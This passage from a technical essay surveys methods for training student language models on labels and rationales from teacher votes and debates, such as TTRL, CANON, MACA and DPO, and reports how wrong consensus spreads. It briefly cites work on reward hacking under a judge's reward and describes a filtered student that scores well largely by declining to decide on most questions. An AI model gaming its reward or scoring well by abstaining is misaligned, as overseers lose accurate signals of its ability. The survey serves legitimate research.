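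Votes split partly because hard problems take many steps to solve. In the simple model that Chen, Xiao and colleagues use, if a solution takes ten steps and an attempt gets each one right at most 90% of the time, independently of the others, two attempts reach the same answer at most 35% of the time. The model assumes that attempts don't share mistakes, but real attempts sometimes do. In one of their examples, six of eight attempts made the same mistake.

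They also report how much the labels help in training, using published results for two methods that reward only the final answer. One method (*TTRL*) rewards a match with the model's own majority vote, and the other rewards a match with an answer key. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over five maths benchmarks. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of private reasoning before it responds.

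| Model and mode | Accuracy before training | Gain from the vote | Gain from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 74.9% | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76.1% | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking | 41.0% | +0.8 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 43.6% | 0.0 | +1.9 |

With thinking mode off, the models start out much weaker, and rewarding them for matching a vote instead of the answer key removed most or all of the gain. With thinking mode on, neither reward improved scores much. Each method used its own training recipe, and the reported scores come from the best checkpoint on each benchmark, so differences of less than a point mean little.

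Chen, Xiao and colleagues address the weak votes by having the model write easier problems related to each hard one. Its attempts agreed an average of 77% of the time on the easier problems, compared with 54% on the originals. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, reads the worked solutions to the easier problems while it scores the student's attempt at the original. Without thinking mode, this raised average accuracy by 13.2 points for the smaller model and 22.7 for the larger. The teacher reads reasoning as well as answers, so we can't infer from these gains how much a better label alone would help. But they suggest that a developer without an answer key should look for agreement on questions the teachers can solve.

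### What a wrong reward can teach

Fine-tuning on "24" raises the probability of that answer even if the student would never have written it. A reward can't do this, because it acts only on answers the student produces. If none of the student's attempts at the pen question ends in 24, every attempt scores 0, so none is above average and the question has no effect on training. Li and colleagues found a similar protection with reverse KL.

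The protection is weak for easy mistakes. A student that answers 24 only 5% of the time has a 19% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts, but an 81% chance in 32 attempts. Many systems also divide each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group. If a share *f* of the attempts matches the agreed answer, the weight on each matching attempt is then

$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

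When rewards are normalized within a group of attempts, an attempt that matches the label gets an advantage of 0.58 if three quarters of the attempts match, 1.73 if a quarter do, and 5.57 if only one of 32 does. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that when consensus is weak, a few attempts that match a doubtful label can dominate the update. It proposes rewarding an answer only when that answer has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. When the teachers supply the label, a few matching attempts can still dominate if the student rarely agrees with the teachers, however sure the teachers are.

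Some researchers are more optimistic about rewards from wrong labels. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found that the majority answer on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, was right only 16.56% of the time, yet 71.71% of the resulting rewards were right. When the label is wrong, an attempt with a different wrong answer still correctly scores 0. *TR-ICRL* feeds these rewards back to the model in its prompt, where knowing that an answer is wrong may well help.

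In reinforcement learning, the benefit is less clear. Suppose the teachers wrongly agree on 24, and a student tries the pen question four times, answering 36, 18, 6 and 24. Three of the four rewards are right, because 36, 18 and 6 are wrong and are rejected. But the rejected attempts score below the average and the 24 scores above it, so training still moves the student towards 24. In the earlier example, where the student answered 8 three times and 24 once, all four rewards were wrong. Lucky rewards are common when the student is guessing and rare when it usually answers correctly.

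Errors can also grow if the trained student helps produce the next set of labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the model produce that answer more often, which increases its majority in the next vote. Labels from fixed teachers don't have this problem.

In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) try to recover correct minority answers. Instead of counting answers, they build a network of attempts, in which attempts are linked more strongly when they share an answer, reason in similar ways and are confident. They prove that a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group under certain conditions. Record 2 would be hard for this method because A is alone, while B and C reason identically, which would probably strengthen the case for 24.

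### *Debate, Train, Evolve*

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, use a debate to produce the label. Three models answer a question and then debate for up to five rounds, until they agree or a majority vote decides the answer. Each debater must explain why its own answer might be wrong and point out a flaw in each of two other arguments. It may change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning. A's concession in Record 2 would break this rule. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K set of school maths problems, these instructions cut from 0.28 to 0.13 the rate at which debaters switched to another model's wrong answer without new reasoning.

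The system stores the question, the consensus answer and a compressed rationale from the debate, and the paper describes the method as learning from debate traces. But its reward for a student's response *y* to a question is

$$r = 2\,[\text{ans}(y) = \hat a] + 0.5\,[y \text{ has the required format}] + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and |*y*| is the length of the response in tokens. The rationale doesn't appear in the reward, nor in the rest of the loss, which limits how far the student can drift from its starting point. So the student learns from the consensus answer and is free to reach it by any argument. For Record 2, a correctly formatted response of 120 tokens would score 2.68 if it ended in 24 and 0.68 if it ended in 8. No amount of brevity could close that gap.

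After one round of training, all six students improved on GSM-Plus, by 8.9 points on average. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 42.0% to 55.9%. On GSM8K, five improved and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, four gained 2.9 to 8.9 points and the other two changed by less than a point.

All six students also beat the three-model debate on GSM-Plus, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The debate with Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 53.3%, so if the labels were about as good on the training questions, nearly half were wrong. A student could still learn from them because the answers are numbers, wrong numbers probably vary widely, and a wrong label does no harm when it matches none of the student's attempts. The paper doesn't report separately on questions where the debaters agreed on a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether the students also learned the debaters'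 shared mistakes.

The training method mattered as much as the labels. Srivastava and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the debate answers, which raised the 1.5B model's GSM-Plus score to 47.3% but lowered the 3B model's from 61.8% to 58.3% and the 7B model's from 68.6% to 67.9%. DPO with the majority answer as the preferred one did better, with scores of 51.3%, 64.3% and 69.9% for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. Reinforcement learning did best, with 55.9%, 69.5% and 74.7%.

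Keeping the questions on which the models agreed at once also helped. Training only on questions that led to a debate lowered scores by 4.4 points on average. That set was smaller, which may explain some of the difference, but much of the benefit evidently came from labels that needed no debate.

A second round, with the trained student back among the debaters, improved accuracy little and often reduced it. The 1.5B model's score on GSM-Plus fell by 2.8 points. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the decline to the student drifting from its original behaviour, and making sampling less random did reduce the decline. A growing majority for wrong answers could also have contributed, but they didn't test for this.

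### Vote shares as a measure of confidence

A developer can also use vote shares to teach a student how sure to be. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FROM HIDDEN STATES TO STATED CONFIDENCE*, had a model answer each of a set of factual questions 20 times, writing out its reasoning and a confidence score out of 100 each time. They then replaced the scores and trained students on the edited responses. For one student, the new scores came from the share of the 20 attempts that gave the same answer. For another, they came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it answers. The training text was otherwise prepared in the same way, so differences in the students' confidence come from the scores.

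Vote shares were much better calibrated than the original model's overconfident scores. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, they reduced Qwen3-14B's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.542 to 0.236. The probe reduced it to 0.113.

Much of the difference between the two students came from 13.4% of the questions, on which the vote share understated the model's accuracy by 0.38. The student trained on vote shares copied this error in its labels, while the student trained on the probe did not. One cause may be that correct answers with different wording were counted as separate votes. Having too little confidence in answers that are often right is a milder fault than learning wrong answers.

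The comparison isn't quite fair to voting, because Xi and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 questions with known answers, while vote shares can be calculated without them. But using known answers didn't guarantee good labels. For a third student, they set the score to the share of attempts that were correct. On multiple-choice questions, this estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions much more closely than the probe did, but the student's calibration error was 0.109, compared with 0.023 for the student trained on the probe. They suggest that a student can generalise only from the part of a label it can predict from the question, and has to memorise the rest. If so, the errors that spread to new questions are those the student can predict from the question, which also follows from the argument about pack prices.

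None of these methods detected consistent mistakes. When the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the confidence from every source stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Debate text for the labeller, labels for the student

A debate can improve labels even when a separate model decides which answers are right. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels data for a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had two models argue for and against each answer to a science question. A weak model read their final explanations and decided whether each answer was right, and its decisions became the strong student's labels.

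Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the weak models to use such debates. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued opposite sides for three turns. The researchers then trained a weak model, Qwen-7B, on half the questions with known answers, adding the debate transcripts to its input. Four weak models, each trained with a different set of debates, labelled the other half. The researchers averaged their predictions to get soft labels, such as a 70% chance that an answer was correct. The strong student, also Qwen-14B, trained on the questions and these labels, without the transcripts.

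The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The ceiling is a strong model trained on the known answers.

| Dataset | Weak model alone | Student, labels made without debate | Student, one weak model with debate | Student, four weak models with different debates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
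| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Even without debate, every student beat the weak model that labelled its data. To measure the benefit of debate, Lang and colleagues use the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

On SciQ, recovery rose from 44.1% to 76.5%, a gain of only 1.1 points in accuracy. On AnthropicHH, where even the ceiling is close to the 50% expected from guessing, a recovery of 70% amounts to 1.4 points.

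Adding debate to a single weak model improved the student by at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from averaging four weak models that had read different debates. Four models that had read the same debates did little better than one, so the variety of arguments seems to matter. But the comparison includes no group of four trained without any debate, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from averaging alone. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the debaters' trouble with long transcripts.

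Whether further turns of debate help may depend on the labeller. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge's verdicts as the training reward. When the judge was weakened so that it could hardly solve the problems itself, the trained models' accuracy rose with each added turn, from one to three. With the normal judge, the third turn gave no advantage in preliminary experiments. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that when a weak judge labelled answers to code and logic tasks, a proposed solution and one opening speech from a critic worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. For some pairs of models, debate did not help at all.

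## Training on the winning rationale

A rationale trains the student on the steps that lead to the answer 8 as well as on the answer itself. From A's argument in Record 1, the student could learn to count the packs and multiply by the price of a pack. The same method gives the cost of 30 pens at 3 dollars for 10, which is 9 dollars. A student trained only on the label "8" would have to work out the method for itself to answer the new question.

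Wrong rules carry over just as easily. In Record 2, a vote selects "12 times 2", and the same rule prices the 30 pens at 90 dollars. Training on this rationale probably influences the student more than training on the label "24", because fine-tuning adds up the loss over every token. If the argument takes 40 tokens and the answer takes one, 40 of the 41 loss terms train the student to write out the wrong rule. D's discount argument, which also gave 8 dollars for the 12 pens, would price the 30 pens at 27 dollars.

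Rationales have one safety advantage over labels, because a reviewer can read the reasoning and find the mistake. When the wrong answer is 24, for example, a reviewer can spot the error from "12 times 2" but not from "24" alone.

### What the written steps add

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, developed an early form of rationale distillation, with a single teacher. They prompted PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, to write a label and a rationale for each question. They then trained much smaller students on two tasks, with a prefix on the input to tell the student whether to predict the label or write the rationale. The loss combines the two:

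$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

where *λ* sets the weight of the rationale. After training, the student can give the label alone, so the rationales add nothing to the cost of running it.

Hsieh and colleagues trained a student with 220 million parameters to predict human labels and, as a separate task, to generate PaLM's rationales. It scored 49.6% on ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, compared with 43.6% when trained on the labels alone. On three other benchmarks, the rationales added 1.1 to 2.9 points. Joining the rationale and the label into one target text gave 43.5% on ANLI, so the whole gain there depended on keeping the tasks separate. Rationales from a model with 20 billion parameters helped less than PaLM's. Hsieh and colleagues left the effect of rationale quality to future work.

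The gap can be far larger on maths. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on a teacher's full reasoning with students trained only on final answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% with the reasoning and 5.2% without it, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% with it and 6.1% without it.

Much of that gap may arise because a student trained on bare answers learns to answer without writing out any working first. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Committee*, measured 64.4% on GSM8K for an instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model before any distillation. Training on bare answers therefore seems to suppress a skill the student already has. Rewarding the agreed answer, as in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, avoids this problem because the student still writes its own working.

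### CANON: a solution to read, not to copy

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) describes CANON, a method that uses an agreed solution without making the student copy it. The agreement is among 32 attempts by one model, each made without access to the others. There is no debate and no second model.

The most common answer among the 32 attempts becomes the agreed answer. From the attempts that reach it, CANON picks the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A frozen copy of the model then reads the question together with this solution, under a prompt that describes the solution as correct whether or not it is. The copy writes nothing. It goes through all 32 attempts, including those that disagreed, and at each token it gives its probabilities for the next one. The student sees only the question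 and its own attempt so far, and trains to match those probabilities. For one question, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{i,<t})\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid q, s, y_{i,<t})\big)$$

where *yᵢ* is the *i*th attempt, *s* is the agreed solution and *p₀* is the frozen copy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, *D*_JS, averages how far each of two distributions lies from their midpoint. It is 0 when they are equal and never exceeds 0.69.

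Suppose the next word in an attempt at the pen question leads either to counting packs or to multiplying 12 by 2, and the student gives these options probabilities of 20% and 80%. A copy of the student that has read A's solution might give 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.28, and training moves the student towards counting packs. A copy that has read B's solution might give 5% and 95%. The divergence is then only 0.03, because the student already tends to make this mistake. If outside teachers supplied B's solution to a student that counted packs 90% of the time, the divergence would be 0.43. Wrong solutions from other models could therefore harm a student more than its own wrong solutions would.

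Gkountouras and colleagues tested what the solution contributes by changing only what the frozen copy reads. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 83 problems from AMC 2023, a maths competition, and 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The model trained on the test questions themselves, with the answers included only in the last row. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts.

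| What the frozen copy reads | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Placeholder text with no content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| Agreed answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| Agreed solution to another problem | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| Agreed solution | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Solution verified with an answer key | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The agreed answer alone produced about a third of CANON's gain. Even that third may have little to do with the answer, since a solution to the wrong problem worked equally well. Adding the relevant steps to the answer raised scores by another 7.0 points on AMC and 7.4 on GPQA. Nothing else in the training changed, so this is unusually clear evidence that the reasoning contains information that the answer doesn't.

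Verifying the solutions made no clear difference on AMC but added 7.9 points on GPQA. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 38% of the GPQA questions and 17% of the AMC problems, so there were more errors to correct with the answer key on GPQA. But the verified solutions also revealed answers to the test questions. When the researchers trained on AMC and tested on GPQA, the model scored 49.9% with verified solutions and 48.9% with agreed ones.

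Those results also show that some of what a model learns through CANON carries over to new questions. Training on AMC raised the GPQA score by 5.0 points and the AIME 2024 score from 32.5% to 39.5%. Rewarding the majority answer, as *TTRL* does, gave 36.7% on AIME 2024. On 29 problems from the 2026 AIME, which postdate the model's training data, the score with CANON went from 36.1% to 37.1%, a change within the noise. When the researchers trained seven models on each of five benchmarks, 34 of the 35 scores improved.

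### Why copying the same solution did less

Gkountouras and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, again on AMC.

| Version | AMC |
|---|---|
| CANON | 76.5 |
| Forward KL in place of Jensen–Shannon | 78.2 |
| Three agreed solutions per question | 75.6 |
| 4 attempts per question | 73.0 |
| 64 attempts per question | 76.1 |
| Training only on attempts that reached the agreed answer | 73.0 |
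| Training only on questions where at least half the attempts agreed | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the agreed solution | 67.4 |
| Second round, with new attempts | 77.4 |
| Third round | 76.4 |

Fine-tuning on the agreed solution gained 1.4 points, compared with 10.5 for CANON. The model had written that solution itself, and CANON had picked it partly because the model gave it a high probability, so raising that probability further probably changed little. A student might learn more from another teacher's solution, which would be less familiar. CANON also trains on every attempt. When an attempt goes wrong, the copy's probabilities show the student where the attempt departed from the agreed reasoning. Leaving out the attempts that disagreed reduced the gain by 3.5 points.

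A student may also learn to predict a good text without learning to use it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a pilot with a related method, in which training on verified corrections made students better at predicting new corrections but not reliably better at recovering from mistakes. But the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of the test questions right, which left little room to improve.

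The copy has to stay frozen. In a test on 390 other problems, the score was 72.1% with a frozen copy but fell to zero when the copy changed along with the student.

Forward KL scored 1.7 points higher than the divergence the researchers had selected on separate questions. In *ErrOPD*, though, forward KL passed on planted errors far more readily than reverse KL. The AMC scores don't show whether the same happened here, but the two results together are a reason not to choose a training rule by average accuracy alone.

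### When the agreed solution is wrong

Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 per-question results from three models and sorted them by the untrained model's majority answer. They counted the majority as confident if at least half the attempts gave that answer.

| Majority answer before training | Cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right but unsure | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right and confident | 875 | +4.3 |
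| Wrong but weakly held | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong and confident | 41 | −3.0 |

CANON helped most where the model could find the right answer but often missed it. More surprisingly, weakly held wrong answers gave a small gain. This may have the same cause as the gain from reading a solution to another problem, which also contained no correct steps for the question at hand.

Keeping only questions with strong agreement lowered the score because it discarded the cases that gained 21.5 points and kept the confident mistakes, the only cases in the table that got worse.

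The loss of 3.0 points probably understates how much the wrong answers spread, because when most attempts already give the same wrong answer, few right ones remain to lose. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, 24, in 20 of its 32 attempts at the pen question, the right answer, 8, in two, and something else in the other ten. If training moves it to 24 in 30 attempts and 8 in one, its accuracy falls by 3 points, but it answers 24 31 points more often. Gkountouras and colleagues don't report how much more often models gave the wrong answer, but they do report that the average share of attempts giving the most common AMC answer rose from 68% to 81%. On GPQA, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on 13 questions and from right to wrong on eight.

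Confident mistakes made up only 2.7% of cases, but the solutions were independent samples from a single model. Debate tends to turn weak majorities into unanimous ones, whether or not they are right, so confident mistakes would probably be more common in a CANON-style method that drew its solutions from debates.

The student may also be unable to follow another teacher's solution, even a correct one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this by showing the student part of a verified solution and measuring how often the student can finish it correctly. If a student reads that 12 pens make four packs and still can't get to 8 dollars, A's argument is a poor training example for that student. CANON's solutions are probably easier for the student to follow, since the student's own starting model wrote them.

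### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Checking against an answer key removes "12 times 2" but keeps D's discount argument. Right answers with faulty reasoning can be common on medical questions. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checks reasoning step by step and finds that after a student learned to imitate a stronger teacher, its answers became more accurate but its steps became less reliable. The distilled student's reasoning contained more errors than the reasoning it was compared with, even when both reached the right answer. A chain can wrongly rule out a diagnosis and still reach the right answer, because a later step corrects the mistake or because the false claim was about an option that didn't affect the answer.

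Developers sometimes create such chains themselves by showing a teacher the known answer to a problem it can't solve and asking for an argument that reaches it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) had one model write reasoning for the same problems with and without the answer in view. All the reasoning used for training reached the right answer, but the student trained on reasoning written with the answer in view did much worse. Those chains tended to state the answer near the start and then justify it. The effect was large on tasks that needed a derivation and absent on tasks that didn't. It also appeared with code, even though every program used for training had passed its tests.

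A teacher in a debate can be in a similar position, as B may have been when it changed its answer to 8 in Record 1. The experiment involved no debate, but it gives a developer some reason to prefer A's opening argument, which A wrote before seeing any other answer.

Other experiments suggest that training a student on wrong steps often does little harm to its final answers. In one comparison in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a student trained on right answers with incorrect reasoning gave the right final answer 79.3% of the time, and a student trained on correct reasoning did so 82.0% of the time. On one measure of the reasoning itself, though, the first student's accuracy was 21.6% and the second's was 60.0%. Across three sets of questions, neither kind of reasoning was consistently better for final answers, and on one set a student trained without any reasoning gave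 more right answers than either of the others.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) goes further and trains students on long chains of reasoning that end in wrong answers. These students did about as well as students trained on chains with right answers, and the two groups had similar internal representations. The paper interprets this to mean that both kinds of text teach the same pattern of reasoning. For example, a student can learn to break a problem into parts from an argument that contains an arithmetic error.

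These results are reassuring about scattered errors but, as with labels, less reassuring about a mistake that all the teachers share. A student could learn that mistake along with the useful habit of working in steps.

### Peer review among teachers

Catching arguments like D's requires checking the reasoning. In *Learning from Committee*, Li and colleagues had the teachers do this, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Mixtral-8x7B. The student first answered the training questions, and the teachers wrote rationales only for those it got wrong. Each teacher then scored the other two teachers' rationales from 1 to 5, with the known answer in its prompt as a hint. A rationale entered the training data if its average score was at least 4. The teachers never discussed or revised the rationales.

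The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two maths benchmarks, one commonsense benchmark and one logic benchmark. Every trained student also learned from the teachers' comments on its original mistakes.

| Student | Before training | GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | Three teachers, no review | Three teachers, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 30.3 | 43.4 | 42.1 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 65.1 |
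| Llama3.1-8B | 63.8 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 70.0 |

Without review, training on rationales from three teachers worked slightly worse than training on those from GPT-3.5-Turbo alone. With review, it worked better by 2.0 to 6.5 points. But the reviewers could see the right answer, so they could reject a rationale for its wrong answer as well as for bad reasoning. In one printed example, the correct price of a box of cookies is 3 dollars. Reviewers gave scores of 1 or 2 to the teachers that answered 13 and 15, and two 5s to the one that answered 3. Li and colleagues report no student trained on rationales filtered only by final answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking the reasoning.

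Human annotators also checked a sample, which gives a rough idea of how well the peer review caught faulty arguments. On 100 logic questions, the three teachers gave 113 responses with the right final answer. The annotators accepted the reasoning in 92 of these and rejected it in 21. The peer review accepted 102, so at least ten of those had reasoning that the annotators rejected. The review therefore removed at most 11 of the 21 arguments like D's, and possibly fewer, since some of the 11 responses it rejected may have been sound. The study's figure of 90.35% for the accuracy of peer review is the number of responses the annotators accepted divided by the number the review accepted, averaged over the three teachers. It doesn't show whether the annotators and the review accepted the same responses.

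This method would handle Record 2 correctly only because the prompt includes the known answer. Suppose the teachers had to review one another's opening arguments without it, and gave a 5 to any argument they agreed with and a 1 to any other. A's argument would get two 1s. B's and C's would each get a 1 from A and a 5 from the other, for an average of 3. No argument would pass, just as under a unanimity rule. After A joins the others, "12 times 2" would get two 5s and pass.

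### Predicting which rationale is right

When only a few questions have reliable answers, a developer can train a selector on those. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (Feng, 2026) used 4,330 questions about restaurants, each with written evidence and one response from each of three teachers. For some questions, the model had to judge whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. For others, it had to make a recommendation, but only if the evidence was good enough.

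The selector, which Feng calls a gate, was a simple statistical model trained on 353 questions with labels checked by people. It used features such as the teachers' agreement, the teacher's stated confidence and a verifier's assessment to estimate the chance that a teacher's decision was right. It kept 8,578 of the 12,990 responses. One student was trained on these with equal weights for the responses kept for each question (the hard filter), and another with more weight on those the gate scored higher. The students had only 64 million parameters.

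The table shows averages over three training runs, tested on 267 new questions. The F1 score gives equal weight to each of the five possible decisions, so a student that never makes one of them scores lower. The last column shows the share of questions with insufficient evidence on which the student still gave a verdict or recommendation.

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Unwarranted decisions |
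|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels, no teachers | 58.8% | 0.586 | 43.4% |
| Teachers' answers only | 35.3% | 0.308 | 98.3% |
| One teacher's rationales | 38.0% | 0.340 | 93.8% |
| Three teachers, unfiltered | 46.8% | 0.345 | 63.2% |
| Three teachers, hard filter | 66.0% | 0.530 | 13.5% |
| Three teachers, weighted by gate | 63.4% | 0.477 | 13.5% |

A student could get much of the large apparent improvement from filtering by declining to decide. Of the 267 test questions, 156 had insufficient evidence, so a student that always judged the evidence insufficient would score 58.4% and make no unwarranted decisions. The weighted student came close to doing this with claims, judging the evidence insufficient for all 167 of them in two of its three runs. Over the three runs, it recognised only 3.0% of the supported claims, compared with 78.8% for the unfiltered student. Neither student recognised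 any of the refuted claims.

The test rule may have exaggerated this. The student had to give a verdict a probability of at least 0.55, and its highest probabilities in those two runs were 0.542 and 0.545. The gate also changed the mix of training examples. The number of claims labeled as refuted fell from 1,122 in the source labels to 815 in the filtered data, while the number labeled as having insufficient evidence rose from 1,182 to 1,491. That shift may have made the student more cautious, although the hard filter used the same decisions and had a higher F1 score.

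Feng couldn't establish whether the gate improved the reasoning. Two annotators checked 20 verdicts or recommendations from each student, all from one training run. The evidence supported one of the unfiltered student's answers and none of the weighted student's, but the annotators judged five of the unfiltered student's rationales and 11 of the weighted student's faithful to the evidence. The two samples can't be compared directly, because each includes only cases where that student committed to an answer. The weighted student gave no verdicts on claims in that run, so all 20 of its outputs must have been recommendations.

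The gate's scores are also uncertain for most of the training data. People checked the labels for only 353 of the 4,330 questions, and Feng had no independent labels for testing the gate on the other 3,977. Even an accurate gate would have let through arguments like D's, because it checked only the decision.

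## Using rejected arguments as negative examples

Filters like Feng's gate discard the responses they reject, but a developer could keep these responses and train the student to avoid them. B's opening argument in Record 1 may be worth keeping because it contains a mistake that a capable model actually made. Training on A's argument makes the student more likely to count packs, but it doesn't specifically discourage multiplying 12 by 2, which may be the student's most likely mistake.

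The idea predates most work on distilling debates. *Turning Dust into Gold* (2023) used a teacher's wrong solutions to train a smaller model. MAGDI trained with a loss that pushes right and wrong answers apart. CANON gained less when it left out the attempts that disagreed with the majority.

### What DPO does with a pair

For a question *q*, a preferred text *y⁺* and a rejected text *y⁻*, the DPO loss is

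$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid q)}{p_0(y^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid q)}{p_0(y^- \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where *p₀* is the frozen copy of the student from before training. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred text has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected text. The difference between them is the margin. The constant *β* scales the margin, and *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because both terms are relative to *p₀*, a preference that the student already had doesn't lower the loss.

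Suppose the student initially gives A's argument in Record 1 a probability of 2% and B's argument 5%. Real arguments have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. The margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Some training then raises the probability of A's argument to 3% and lowers that of B's to 1%. The margin is now ln 1.5 − ln 0.2 = 2.01, and if *β* is 0.1, the loss is 0.597. The pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and is now 10% smaller than at the start.

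The loss would be the same if A's argument had fallen to 1% and B's to 0.33%, because it depends only on the margin between them. The student would then be less likely to write either argument, and the lost probability could go to another wrong argument.

### When the vote picks the wrong side

A vote on the opening answers in Record 2 produces two reversed pairs, with B's and C's arguments each preferred to A's correct one. Training on these pairs pushes the student away from A's argument.

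Fine-tuning on "12 times 2" would also make A's argument less likely, but only because probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose the student starts with 30% on A's argument, 50% on "12 times 2" and 20% on other wrong arguments. If fine-tuning raises "12 times 2" to 80% and the rest shrink in proportion, A's argument falls to 12% and the other mistakes to 8%. If DPO instead raises "12 times 2" to 80% by multiplying its weight by 2.54, dividing A's by 2.54 and rescaling the total to 100%, A's argument falls to 7.4% and the other mistakes to 12.6%. The inheritance rate is 30 points either way, but the student trained on the pair gives the right answer less often, so later training that rewards right answers would have fewer of them to reward.

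As with labels, a few reversed pairs do little harm if most pairs on similar questions point the right way. If a share *ε* of them points the wrong way, and the student treats all these questions alike, the average loss is lowest when

$$\beta \times \text{margin} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 30% of the pairs reversed, this is +0.85, and the student still learns to prefer the right argument. With 60% reversed, it is −0.41. When *β* is 0.1, that means a margin of −4.1, which makes the wrong argument about 58 times more probable relative to the right one than before training. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a slight excess of reversed pairs on one kind of question can evidently do a lot of damage.

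Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) support the distinction between scattered and systematic errors. Randomly reversing labels did not change the direction of the learned preference, but reversals concentrated along an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution pulled DPO away from the true preference. The best correction reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, and when 40% of the labels were reversed, no method recovered the true direction. A price per pack could be such a feature if the teachers make mistakes mainly where one appears.

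More data doesn't solve the problem of wrong votes. Wang and colleagues prove that the student's loss, measured by the true preferences, is at most the sum of the training loss, the share of questions on which the vote is wrong, and a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Within each question, their method gives more weight to the pairs the student already satisfies. In Record 2, the preference is reversed in both pairs, so changing their relative weights can't help.

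When the majority is too weak to reward, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* learns only from answers it labels as wrong. Those labels still have to be right, and a rule that rejected the rarest answer would again reject A's.

### MACA: the majority against the minority

Samanta and colleagues ran the main test of preference learning on debates, using a method they call Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). They first published it in 2025, and the figures here come from the February 2026 version. Three copies of a small model, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, debate for two rounds before a vote separates preferred from rejected responses. In most experiments, they trained each model on one maths dataset at a time (MATH, GSM8K or MathQA), using 1,500 questions for training and 500 others for testing. The training prompts usually include what the other copies wrote in the previous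 round.

They compared four ways of using the same debates. One fine-tunes on the majority responses, and another rewards new attempts that match the majority answer. The third is DPO. The fourth, KTO, scores each text separately instead of in pairs:

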